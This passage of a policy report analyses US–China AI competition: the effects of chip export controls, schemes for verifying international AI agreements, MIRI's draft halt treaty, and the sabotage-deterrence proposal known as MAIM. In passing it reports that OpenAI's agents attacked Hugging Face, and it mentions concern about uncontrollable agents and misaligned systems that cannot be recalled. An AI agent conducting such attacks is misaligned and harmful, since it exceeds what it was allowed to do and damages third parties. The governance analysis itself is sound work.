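We can't observe how China's AI industry would have developed without export controls, so all the evidence on their effect is indirect. Chinese models lag American ones by half a year, which is consistent with the controls working, but Chinese developers might have trailed anyway. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was a bigger problem for his company than money. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in 2025 that DeepSeek might become a closer competitor if it had unlimited computing power. Both men had a stake in the policy, since DeepSeek wanted chips and Anthropic supported the controls.

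Companies' efforts to buy and sell chips are better evidence of a shortage. Nvidia and AMD wouldn't have applied to sell 3.4 million chips without expecting customers, even if some requests were inflated. Smuggling weakens the controls, but it also suggests that they restrict supply, because few buyers would pay extra and risk prosecution for chips they could easily get elsewhere.

Graylin, a critic of the controls, estimates that Chinese chips are still one or two generations behind the best Western ones. He accepts that restrictions on Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC have limited what they can do in the near term, but he thinks the controls have also sped up China's development of its own alternatives. Some Chinese developers have already trained models on domestic chips, and the government has pushed leading laboratories to adapt their models to local hardware.

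Beijing's restrictions on H200 purchases fit that account. Beijing seems willing to accept less computing power now to guarantee domestic chipmakers a market. If it were interested only in having the strongest possible models next year, it would have let Chinese companies buy as many chips as they could. Beijing had wanted a domestic chip industry long before October 2022, so the controls can't be the whole cause, but they gave Chinese companies a strong reason to buy local chips.

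Graylin claims that the gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 12–14 months to 2–3 months while Washington tightened its controls. His 2–3 month figure is well below most of the comparisons described earlier, and some of his evidence concerns how many people use Chinese models, which depends on price as well as ability. A narrowing gap also wouldn't prove that the controls had failed, because Chinese developers could have copied American methods more effectively while still being short of chips.

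Efficient training methods also help the follower less than critics sometimes suggest. DeepSeek showed that a company can train strong models with relatively few chips, and the shortage may have encouraged it to learn how. But it published its methods, so American companies with many more chips can use the same methods. The follower can therefore train better models on its limited hardware without closing the hardware gap.

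The controls have probably slowed Chinese training at the frontier, though nobody has measured by how much. Their effect should shrink as Chinese chip factories improve, which is an argument for the equipment controls, since they target those factories.

### A longer lead and a faster race

Export controls can increase the American lead without slowing AI development in the United States. In the earlier example, the best American model had an invented score of 120 and the best Chinese one 113. Suppose both countries would gain 14 points a year without controls, but controls reduce China's gain to 10.

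| After two years | Without controls | With controls |
|---|---|---|
| American score | 148 | 148 |
| Chinese score | 141 | 133 |
| Gap | 7 points | 15 points |
| Gap after the United States then pauses for six months | none | 10 points |

The controls more than double the gap, but American AI is equally advanced with or without them. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends on how far the leader's capabilities are ahead of safety, so a control that holds back only the follower leaves the danger unchanged. It reduces the danger only if the leader uses the longer lead to slow down. In the example, the United States loses its whole lead if it pauses for six months without controls, but with controls it can pause that long and still have a larger lead than it started with.

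Export controls on chips slow China's part of the race. That delay gives everyone more time to prepare if Chinese developers would otherwise reach dangerous capabilities with weaker safeguards. But the main danger may come from an American model, as it did when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and controls on chip exports to China would not have prevented that attack.

The controls may speed up American developers a little. When factories can't meet demand, a chip that isn't sold to China can go to an American customer, and the GAIN AI Act would have required sellers to offer chips to American customers first. On the same rough assumptions as before, 880,000 more chips would have increased China's stock by three-quarters but would increase the American stock by only about 5 percent. Redirecting them therefore widens the American lead far more than it speeds up American developers.

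### Whose choices the controls change

Export controls on chips mainly affect the interstate race. They raise the cost of computing power for Chinese developers, and they reach foreign suppliers such as ASML because those suppliers depend on American technology. They don't require OpenAI or Anthropic to test a model for longer, so a policymaker worried about competition between those companies needs a different measure.

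The controls also depend on companies that lose money by complying with them. Nvidia had told investors to expect nothing from China, but it earned $2.4 billion in the region from less advanced chips in the three months to October 2026. ASML expects about a fifth of this year's revenue to come from there. A chip seller wants as many customers as possible, including rival laboratories and countries, so its interests differ from those of a government or developer trying to stay ahead.

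The government needs these sellers to find out who their customers are. But a seller that checks carefully may discover a reason to cancel a profitable order, so it has an incentive not to. The new rule's presumption against data centres that won't identify their customers is a good response to this problem. The 25 percent payment on H200 sales was a mistake, because it gave the government its own financial reason to approve exports it had previously restricted for national security.

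Allied governments can also weaken the controls. The Cairo Review describes Japan and the Netherlands as unwilling participants from the start. If an allied supplier replaces an American one, the United States loses the sale and China still gets the machine. The MATCH Act's negotiations are meant to prevent this, but its threat to impose controls on allies if the negotiations fail could make them less willing to help next time.

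### Time for caution or a harder rivalry

Supporters of the controls can reasonably argue that they make it easier for the United States to slow down. A president who thinks China is two years behind can allow more time for safety testing than one who thinks it is two months behind. Graylin himself accepts that some controls might give the United States time to adapt and strengthen its defences in a direct conflict, although he wants them limited to military and mass-casualty threats.

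But so far the federal government has not promised to use any of the time the controls gain to proceed more cautiously. The Trump administration has tightened the controls while rejecting a slowdown at home. This gives American companies a longer lead, but they keep racing one another at the same speed. Amodei's proposal is more coherent in this respect because it combines chip restrictions with pacing.

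Critics say the controls make the interstate race more dangerous. The Cairo Review essay, by a writer who has also worked with Graylin on the subject, argues that they have hardened the rivalry, invited retaliation and blocked cooperation on safety. By May 2025 China had responded by banning exports of critical minerals and rare earths. The essay also warns that Beijing might act against Taiwan if it believed chips made there were about to give the United States a permanent advantage. That risk is hard to assess, but players in the Intelligence Rising games also found that disrupting the chip supply made the situation less stable.

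The claim about safety cooperation looks too strong after the events of 2026. On 17 November Beijing threatened countermeasures against the new remote-access rule. Two days later Xi Jinping met Trump in Shenzhen, and China's account of the meeting included a call for more coordination on AI risks but did not mention chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The two governments had already agreed in principle to explore a way to notify each other of serious AI incidents. This shows that they can discuss safety while arguing about chips, although the notification system is not yet operating.

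The bills in the defence package could further strain those talks. Trump can loosen a Commerce Department rule in exchange for concessions from Beijing, but he would have much less freedom to loosen a ban Congress had written into law.

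## Agreements between states and how compliance is checked

Export controls don't need the rival government's consent, but a shared limit on AI does. A treaty binds only the states that join it. No court can impose such a limit on the United States or China, and both can veto UN Security Council decisions. Governments can also usually leave a treaty they have joined. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires only three months' notice, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, three years before its first nuclear test.

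States therefore have to rely on one another's reactions to deter cheating. If China secretly trained a forbidden model, the United States might respond by resuming its own training, imposing sanctions or attacking the project once it found out. *Verification*, or checking that the other parties are keeping an agreement, has to work fast enough to leave time for that response.

Suppose a secret project needs 300 days to produce a dangerous model. Inspectors find it after 120 days, governments argue about the evidence for 60 days, and the injured state needs 90 days to train a comparable model. The response is ready on day 270, 30 days before the secret project finishes. If governments argue for 100 days instead, the response comes ten days too late, even though inspectors found the project just as early.

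### From a hotline to a halt

A state needs to check compliance with an agreement more closely when it has more to lose if the other side cheats. Possible AI agreements range from a telephone hotline between governments to a complete halt in AI development.

| Agreement | What a state would need to check | What it loses if the other side cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | that somebody answers and tells the truth | a warning it might not have had anyway |
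| Rules on military use | that a person approved an attack | some speed in a war |
| Shared testing | that the tested model is the one in use | confidence in a test result |
| Limits on training | where the chips are and what they are doing | part or all of its lead |
| A halt | the same, for much smaller groups of chips, and research too | possibly its security |

The table ranks agreements by how much checking they need, not by how easy they are to check. A rule on military use would be very hard to verify, because nobody outside a command post can tell whether an officer or a program chose a target. But governments may still follow such a rule because they also fear that their own weapons could malfunction.

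Governments can start shared testing without any checks if they only exchange methods. Once one government relies on another's results, it needs to know that nobody has swapped the model after testing. A tester could record a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the model's weights, and compare it with the fingerprint of the model in use. This comparison would require access to the computers running the model.

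A complete halt to frontier training is in one respect simpler to check than a limit, because any frontier training is a violation and inspectors need not distinguish a permitted run from one that is slightly too large. But a cheater has more to gain under a halt, since everyone else has stopped, so smaller violations matter.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have agreed on only the least demanding of these measures. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, he and Trump established a dialogue about AI and promised a channel for reporting incidents. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", and describes the dialogue as a way to "exchange views on risks and benefits" (quoted in The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree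 to establish AI communication channel*, 2026).

China's official account, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), is almost the same but uses the term "artificial intelligence". The Chinese commerce ministry added that Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the dialogue as part of their trade talks, and that they had already held a first session (announcement reproduced in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*). Both men have direct access to their presidents. The drawback is that a dispute over tariffs could easily interrupt talks about runaway AI.

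The incident channel had no starting date when the two governments announced it. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out that they also hadn't said which incidents would justify using it or what information they would share. These details matter in a case like July's attack on Hugging Face. If American agents got into a Chinese power company's network, Beijing would need to know within hours whether it was under attack. For that to happen, an official in Washington would have to know which laboratory to call, and Beijing would have to believe the answer it received.

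CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. According to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, Bessent has suggested that the dialogue could cover how to respond to uncontrollable agents and how to keep cyber and biological weapons capabilities from non-state groups. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that, before the Shenzhen meeting in November, he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

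Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and their governments described the result differently. In the Chinese account, which Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) takes from Xinhua, Xi called for both countries to guard against safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The account presents this as something the two countries should do, and it doesn't mention military decisions.

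The American account came from Bessent, who told CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the agreement in ways that don't mean the same thing. He first spoke of "any military decisions", then of "major military actions", and finally of not launching a major operation without a human being involved. Under the last version, a commander could approve an operation and let a swarm of drones choose every target.

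In November 2024, Xi and President Biden affirmed a narrower principle, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version would extend this to conventional war, where AI is already far more useful. Neither government has explained how the new understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

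On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump also rejected global regulation of AI and warned that rules could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). Before the September summit, he had written that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same (Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*). But China's foreign ministry publicly supports a central role for the United Nations in governing AI. China hasn't offered to admit American inspectors, which would be much harder than supporting a UN role.

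The two governments have not announced a treaty, inspections, compulsory reports or penalties. The plan for an incident channel may even have become less definite. In September they agreed to establish it, but The Straits Times wrote after the Shenzhen meeting that they had agreed "in principle to explore" a notification mechanism. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they also have tariffs and a trade truce to settle. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told AFP in November that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

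### How often inspectors need to look

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) bases its goals for detecting missing nuclear material on roughly how long a state would need to turn the material into part of a weapon. It aims to detect missing plutonium or highly enriched uranium within about a month, and natural or low-enriched uranium, which needs much more processing, within a year.

The same reasoning applies to training runs. A hidden site with 10,000 H100-class chips, about the smallest that satellites can reliably spot, would take about 290 days to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations. If the operator starts the day after an annual inspection, the model is ready 76 days before the inspectors return. With quarterly inspections, the inspectors return when the run is less than a third complete.

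Better algorithms shorten the time available. The table assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, as in Barnett's estimate, and that the operator always starts right after an inspection.

| When the run starts | Days needed for the same capability | Yearly inspection | Quarterly inspection | Monthly inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 289 | 76 days too late | 198 days to spare | 259 days to spare |
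| In one year | 96 | 269 days too late | 5 days to spare | 66 days to spare |
| In two years | 32 | 333 days too late | 59 days too late | 2 days to spare |

An agreement that permanently limited inspections to once a quarter would become nearly useless within about a year. A hidden site with three times as many chips would make it nearly useless immediately. Negotiators could let a technical body change the schedule, but governments dislike giving such bodies the power to demand more access.

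Surprise inspections prevent an operator from timing its activity around visits or clearing out a building beforehand, but they can miss a run by chance. If visits come at random and average one a year, there is a 45 percent chance that none falls within a 289-day run. At an average of four a year, the chance is about 4 percent. Combining scheduled and surprise visits would guarantee a maximum gap between visits and make concealment harder.

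Inspectors can only check sites they know exist. Before 1991, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear facilities while the government ran a secret weapons programme elsewhere. They uncovered the programme only after the Gulf War, and more frequent visits to the declared facilities wouldn't have exposed it sooner.

Detecting a run also doesn't undo the training already done. An operator caught on day 91 can copy the partly trained model and continue on other chips, so an agreement would need rules for surrendering or destroying the model. A state with plenty of computing power can tolerate slower detection, though, because with 100,000 H100s it could match the hidden site's entire run in 29 days. But keeping that many chips ready revives Forethought's worry about a sudden surge if the agreement collapses.

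### Six ways to look for cheating

Researchers have proposed several ways to check what states and companies do with their chips. Each method reveals something that the state or company being checked might prefer to keep secret, and none is in use under an international AI agreement.

| Method | What it can detect | What it exposes | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | missing or unexplained chips | how much computing power each owner has | only as private estimates and sellers' records |
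| Satellites and power data | large undeclared data centres | their location, size and electricity use | yes |
| On-site inspection | the number, type and wiring of chips | the layout and security of the site | for nuclear and chemical plants |
| Workload records | forbidden training at a known site | research plans, and possibly the model | companies keep logs, but nobody checks them internationally |
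| On-chip mechanisms | a chip's location or the work it has done | details of its use, and possibly a way in for spies | partly |
| Whistleblowers | secret sites and false records | the people who report them | some national legal protection |

A *chip registry* is a list of who owns each advanced chip and where it is. Most other checks would depend on it, because inspectors can't tell that chips are missing unless they know how many there should be. In Epoch AI's data, about 4.5 million frontier AI chips have no known owner, enough for 450 sites of 10,000 chips each, though that doesn't mean anyone is hiding them. A registry could start with new chips, which come from a handful of factories, but the existing unrecorded chips would take years to wear out or become obsolete. China's own chip factories would also have to report their output.

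Satellites can find buildings and cooling equipment without the other state's permission. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union made this practical for nuclear weapons by promising not to interfere with each other's satellites or deliberately hide missiles from them. An AI agreement could include similar promises. Electricity records can narrow the search but can't show what the computers are doing. If each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, 10,000 chips use 14 megawatts, which an ordinary factory might also use.

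*On-site inspection* can settle whether a suspicious building contains AI chips. Inspectors could count the chips, compare their serial numbers with the registry and check whether the connections are fast enough for a large training run. The main problem is access, because a state may refuse to open a military base. The Chemical Weapons Convention addresses this with the *challenge inspection*, which a member can request almost anywhere in another member's territory. Yet no member requested one in the convention's first 25 years, partly because a request is a public accusation and a failed one would be embarrassing.

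Inspectors need workload records because a legal data centre can be used for illegal training. A developer would log each job and regularly save copies of the model during training. Inspectors would repeat the calculations for parts of the log and check whether the results match. If a developer has falsified 5 percent of a log with thousands of segments, inspectors who repeat 60 segments chosen at random have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false one, since 0.95⁶⁰ is about 0.05. They would need the model and some of its training data to do this, so the two countries would have to build a secure place for the work that neither could use for spying.

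Repeating the recorded jobs reveals false entries in the log but not missing ones. If the developer failed to record a thousand chips, inspectors would have to compare the log with the number of chips on site to find out.

*On-chip mechanisms* would make the hardware itself produce evidence. A chip might confirm its location, sign a record of the work it has done, or stop working unless it regularly receives a new permit. Some current chips, including the H100, can already prove to a remote customer that they are genuine and running in a protected mode. But that protection is mainly meant to stop a cloud company from reading its customers' data, and it wasn't built to resist a government that owns the chip and can take it apart.

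The owner must also trust that the mechanism does nothing else. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in its H20 chips. Nvidia denied that there were any. China is unlikely to accept an American mechanism that could switch off Chinese data centres. It might be more willing to attach a separate monitoring device that engineers from both countries had designed and inspected.

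Whistleblowers can reveal things that hardware monitoring can't, including a project's purpose. In 1989 a Soviet scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain and described a huge biological weapons programme that his government had hidden for years. A large AI project needs many people, so secrecy is difficult even if each of them is unlikely to talk. If 200 employees each had an independent 1 percent chance of reporting the project within a year, the chance of at least one report would be 87 percent, compared with 18 percent if each had a 0.1 percent chance. Employees of a Chinese military laboratory would take much greater risks by reporting than employees of a Californian company, so an agreement that relied mostly on whistleblowers would make Chinese violations harder to detect than American ones.

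These methods are more useful together, because an operator who fools one may still be caught by another. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) concludes that states could eventually rely on six largely independent approaches, some based on chips or attached devices and others on people. But it adds that many of the technologies have yet to be built or tested against serious attempts to defeat them. Satellites, chip counts and human sources could support a rough agreement soon, while an agreement that depends on knowing exactly what each chip computes would have to wait until the technology is ready.

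### MIRI's draft agreement

The draft agreement from MIRI, a research nonprofit, contains the strictest of the compute caps compared earlier. It would create a coalition led by the United States and China to prevent anyone from building superintelligence until they could do so safely. Much of the text is about verification because MIRI expects the parties to distrust one another.

The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require developers to declare runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ and accept monitoring. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a registered, monitored facility. The parties would also ban research that could lead to superintelligence or make the agreement impossible to verify, for example by finding ways to train powerful models without specialised chips.

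The low limit of 16 chips follows from the limit on training. Sixteen H100s at 40 percent utilisation would take about five years to complete a run of 10²⁴ operations, so a small unregistered group of chips poses little danger by itself. But someone who secretly connected 20 such groups could finish the run in 90 days. Enforcing the agreement therefore requires preventing people from combining small groups as well as finding large data centres.

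Barnett and Scher, who both work at MIRI, distinguish building the ability to stop AI development, which they call an *off switch*, from deciding to stop. They argue that even people who doubt the danger of superintelligence should want an off switch, since it could also help against terrorism and other threats. This distinction makes the proposal easier to adopt in stages, because governments could register chips and practise inspections while still disagreeing about whether to halt. Barnett and Scher favour a halt that could last for decades, but concede that it is not a complete strategy and would delay the benefits of AI.

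One objection to the draft is that its checks would intrude on ordinary research. Governments would have to monitor university computer rooms as well as frontier laboratories. They would also have to decide which mathematical ideas were too dangerous to publish, and a government could use that power to suppress competitors or critics. Of the four main risks Barnett and Scher assess for a halt, they rate three as low and one, locking in a bad political order, as medium.

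Another objection is that a country outside the coalition could buy chips and start training, and the members would then have to stop it or let it overtake them. The draft provides for escalating measures, which could eventually include force, against such a project. MIRI can reply that a coalition containing both the United States and China would control most of the relevant supply chain, so few outsiders could get far. But the coalition doesn't exist, and MIRI acknowledges in the draft that there isn't yet the political will to create it.

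### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a different way to restrain states in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They argue that a state won't try to seize a decisive lead if it expects rivals to sabotage the attempt. They call this *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

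A state would first spy on a rival's project to find out how far it had progressed. If the project became threatening, the state could corrupt a training run with a cyberattack or recruit an insider to damage the equipment. If those methods failed, it might attack power stations or bomb the data centre. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest making the threat more stable by explaining in advance what would provoke each response and building large data centres away from cities. They believe states are already close to this situation, so the main task is to manage it.

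Threats of sabotage are attractive because they don't require anyone to sign an agreement. They could work against governments that reject inspectors and countries outside any agreement. They might also make a treaty more appealing, since a state that lets inspectors see that its project is harmless gives its rivals less reason to attack.

The comparison between Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and nuclear deterrence is weak. A nuclear state threatens to retaliate after an attack, and submarines can preserve its ability to do so, whereas a state relying on MAIM must act before its rival succeeds, on uncertain evidence. That makes MAIM closer to preventive war, such as Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor, after which Iraq's weapons work continued in secret on a larger scale.

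AI progress is also gradual, whereas a nuclear explosion is unmistakable. If the United States said it would sabotage a Chinese project that came "close" to superintelligence, neither government would know exactly where the line was. China might cross it by accident, or conclude the threat was a bluff because the United States had tolerated the last ten improvements.

Barnett and Scher point out that MAIM would also require AI projects to be secure enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model, but open enough for rival governments to watch and sabotage them. That range is narrow, and every project has good reasons to improve its security. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high under sabotage and low under a verified halt. These ratings are judgements by people who favour a halt, but the difference is plausible because MAIM depends on states being prepared to attack one another.

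Inspection and sabotage both require good information, because a state can't inspect or sabotage a cluster it can't find. They also face the same timing problem, although a saboteur may be willing to act on weaker evidence than an international inspectorate would accept.

### How well the nuclear comparison holds

Critics of AI treaties often say that AI is much harder to control than nuclear weapons. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) compares AI with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons on eight dimensions and finds that AI has the least favourable conditions on all of them. It is a preliminary working paper by a single author, written with the help of AI models, so its comparison is better treated as a list of arguments to test than as a measurement.

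| Dimension | Nuclear weapons, according to Dasdan | AI, according to Dasdan | How well the contrast holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic value | high, but only military | extreme, military and economic | well |
| Civilian and military uses | separable by enrichment level | inseparable | fairly well, though very large training runs stand out |
| Verification | observable materials | unobservable software | partly, since frontier training needs chips |
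| Reputation | stigma | prestige | well |
| Entry barriers | very high | low | poorly at the frontier, better for copying |
| Substitutes | conventional weapons | none | uncertain |
| Warning time | decades | years | poorly |
| Economic and military incentives | military only | both | well, but it repeats the first dimension |

The economic argument is the strongest. A country can give up nuclear weapons and still have nuclear power, and few companies lose money. If it limits frontier AI, it may give up medicines, productivity and export earnings, and its companies will lobby against the limit. This is a good reason to expect governments to prefer narrow agreements. However, the same argument appears in three of the eight rows in slightly different forms, so the comparison is less one-sided than eight to nothing suggests.

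The claim that AI is unobservable fits finished models, but it applies much less to frontier training, which depends on chips. Chips are easier to observe than software and in that respect are more like enriched uranium. The comparison with uranium could weaken as algorithms improve, because the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls threefold each year, while the amount of enriched uranium needed for a bomb does not.

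Dasdan's table also makes past arms control look easier than it was. It lists chemical and biological weapons as observable through their facilities, but the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union violated it on an enormous scale. Governments also did not have decades of warning about nuclear weapons. The United States built its first bombs in about three years, and the Soviet Union tested its first four years later. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature only in 1968, when five states already had the bomb.

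Dasdan also combines several conditions into an index of how hard a problem is to coordinate. Advanced AI scores about 3,981. If governments ignore the risk of extinction, the score falls to about 1,000, which Dasdan describes as comparable to climate change and bank runs. The difference is fourfold, yet Dasdan claims in the abstract that AI is harder by orders of magnitude. The paper's other main evidence is that Russia and Ukraine rapidly increased their use of drones despite international talks about weapons, but two countries at war are a poor test of whether rivals at peace can agree on limits.

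States have accepted lasting nuclear limits when they could count large objects, such as missiles and reactors, and when a small violation wouldn't change the balance of power. Both conditions could hold for an AI agreement that covers big data centres, as long as frontier training remains expensive. They would not hold if a few hundred hidden chips could give a state a lasting advantage, because even very good inspectors could miss that many.

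### How a treaty reaches companies

A treaty binds governments, and a company has to obey it only if its own country's law says so. The US Supreme Court confirmed in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that many treaties have no direct force in court until Congress passes a law to carry them out. If Trump and Xi signed a limit of 10²⁵ operations, OpenAI could probably exceed it without breaking American law.

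The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, but Congress passed the law applying it to private companies only in October 1998. That law requires chemical companies to report what they produce and admit international inspectors. Inspectors need the owner's consent or a warrant, and the president can refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. An AI treaty would need similar legislation, perhaps built on licensing or audit rules that Congress had already passed for domestic reasons. A broad national-security exception would make the treaty much less useful, because China would most want to inspect the data centres that worked for the military.

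American politics would add to the delay. A formal treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, so Democrats would need as many Republican votes in the Senate as they would to override a veto. A president can make an executive agreement without the Senate, but a later president can usually abandon it just as easily. With either kind of agreement, Congress would still have to pass the law that companies must obey.

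China could carry out a treaty faster than the United States, because its leaders can order companies to comply and don't face an independent legislature. But they could also secretly order a company to continue prohibited work, and American officials couldn't rely on Chinese courts or newspapers to expose them. The United States would therefore need more physical checks in China than China would need in the United States, although Beijing would insist on equal access.

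A treaty can also bind governments, which domestic AI laws often exempt. Two states could agree to limit their military laboratories as well as their companies, but they would have to write this into the treaty and give inspectors a way to check it. If they exempted military projects, a developer could continue forbidden training under a defence contract.

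## How each race speeds up the other, and how to combine levers

The commercial and interstate races affect each other through defence contracts and other links. Governments put pressure on firms through some of these links, and firms alarm governments through others. If a policymaker slows one race but ignores the links, the other race may speed it up again.

### How pressure passes between firms and governments

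Fear of a foreign rival can weaken the rules that domestic firms face. In November 2026 President Trump told CBS that he didn't mind guardrails, but he rejected rules that would put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China (The Indian Express, *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*). He also claimed in the interview that China had no guardrails (Financial Express, *China has no guardrails*), but Chinese regulators held back Baidu's Ernie Bot for about six months while they completed its mandatory security assessment (Abiri, 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*).

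The same fear may shape policy in Beijing. Chinese regulators dropped a blanket licensing requirement from the final version of their 2023 rules on generative AI, and Abiri links the change to competition with the United States. He admits that the evidence is circumstantial, because Chinese officials deliberate in secret. American rhetoric can also undercut Chinese supporters of regulation. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a meeting in Shanghai in 2025, just after the White House published a plan that opened by declaring a race for global dominance. One Chinese participant said this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

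Firms add pressure in the other direction when they cite the foreign rival in their lobbying. By Transformer's count, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its 2025 comments on the administration's AI plan, including in every policy proposal, even one for looser copyright rules on training data. A year earlier, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that SB 1047, a California bill to require safety tests, would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but his main stated objection was that it covered only the most expensive models, so the argument about China may not have been the reason for the veto.

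A product launch in one country can alarm the government of another. On 20 January 2025, the day Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model comparable to OpenAI's o1, after spending a reported $6 million on training (a figure that leaves out most of the development cost). A week later David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, wrote that R1 proved Trump right to revoke the order. The launch can't have caused that decision, made the same day, but it gave Trump a better argument for it and prompted new calls for deregulation. The release of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, set off a similar debate in the summer of 2026. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, wrote that the release had compressed a year of unresolved policy arguments into a single news cycle.

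Governments that fear a rival also support favoured firms with contracts, land and electricity. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer, and the data company Scale AI won a $249 million contract in 2022. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four federal sites for private AI data centres and power plants. This support lowers the cost of racing for the firms that get it, and their domestic competitors have to spend more to keep up.

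### How capability crosses borders

Distillation and open weights move capability from one country to another. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. In one project from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used these to further train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A Chinese team can reuse each answer from an expensive American model as often as it likes.

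Distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for computing power, and the Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying on it too heavily could stifle original work. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap between the two countries has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed and also credited better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously, and both sides have a stake in how the narrowing is explained.

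Open weights transfer more than distillation does, because the recipient gets the whole model. They are also harder to control afterwards, because nobody can block a file that thousands of people have already downloaded. After the weights of Meta's LLaMA model leaked in March 2023, developers quickly built a family of models from them. A company can limit distillation by blocking suspicious accounts, and according to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, Anthropic has stopped users from editing a conversation's history in ways that help them extract the model's reasoning.

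Governments have so far mostly complained. Zhou reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions in July 2026 against Chinese firms whose distillation amounted to theft, but that by mid-October the US hadn't put any company on its Entity List for that reason. Meanwhile, Chinese developers have asked their own regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of a foreign model from organised copying.

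### Abiri's case against deregulation

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, uses the term *Regulation Sacrifice* for the belief that a country should put off safety rules until it has won the race. On this view, each month gained adds more to national security than oversight would. If two rival governments both act on this belief, neither gains on the other and both take more risk. Abiri calls this outcome "mutually assured deregulation".

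He argues that the belief depends on three assumptions. The first is that a burst of speed produces a lasting lead. He disputes this with data from Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes. The best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. Later comparisons still put China about half a year behind, so the American lead has lasted longer than his figures suggest. But a lead that short needs constant renewal, which supports his point that a country can't win first and regulate afterwards.

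The second assumption is that rules slow developers down enough to matter. Abiri replies that good regulation can be fast. A British scheme for testing financial products under supervision cut the average wait for authorisation by 40 percent, and the median American drug review fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after reforms. Both examples compare faster regulators with slower ones, so they don't show that a regulated firm is quicker than an unregulated one, and Baidu's six-month wait suggests the opposite. His claim that the design of a rule matters a great deal is stronger, since an audit needn't delay a model at all.

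The third assumption is that getting ahead makes a country safer, even after counting the dangers it created on the way. Abiri thinks dangerous abilities spread to adversaries within months, so a country that races without safeguards ends up threatened by abilities it developed itself. He accepts that giving up safeguards might be rational if a year of superiority brought decisive benefits.

People who favour racing argue that the first country to build artificial general intelligence could embed its own values in it, and that its lead would compound as the system improved itself. If they are right, a lead of a few months could matter a great deal. Abiri answers that nobody could recall such a system if it proved misaligned, and that a rival could steal or copy it. This weakens the case for racing without safeguards, but it doesn't show that coming second would be safe.

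### How the race story reached Washington

According to Transformer, a publication about AI policy, American fears of losing an AI race to China began with the Chinese government's 2017 AI plan. That year, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun a Manhattan Project for artificial general intelligence and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep pace. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2021, a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt called for the Pentagon to spend five times as much on AI and for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment.

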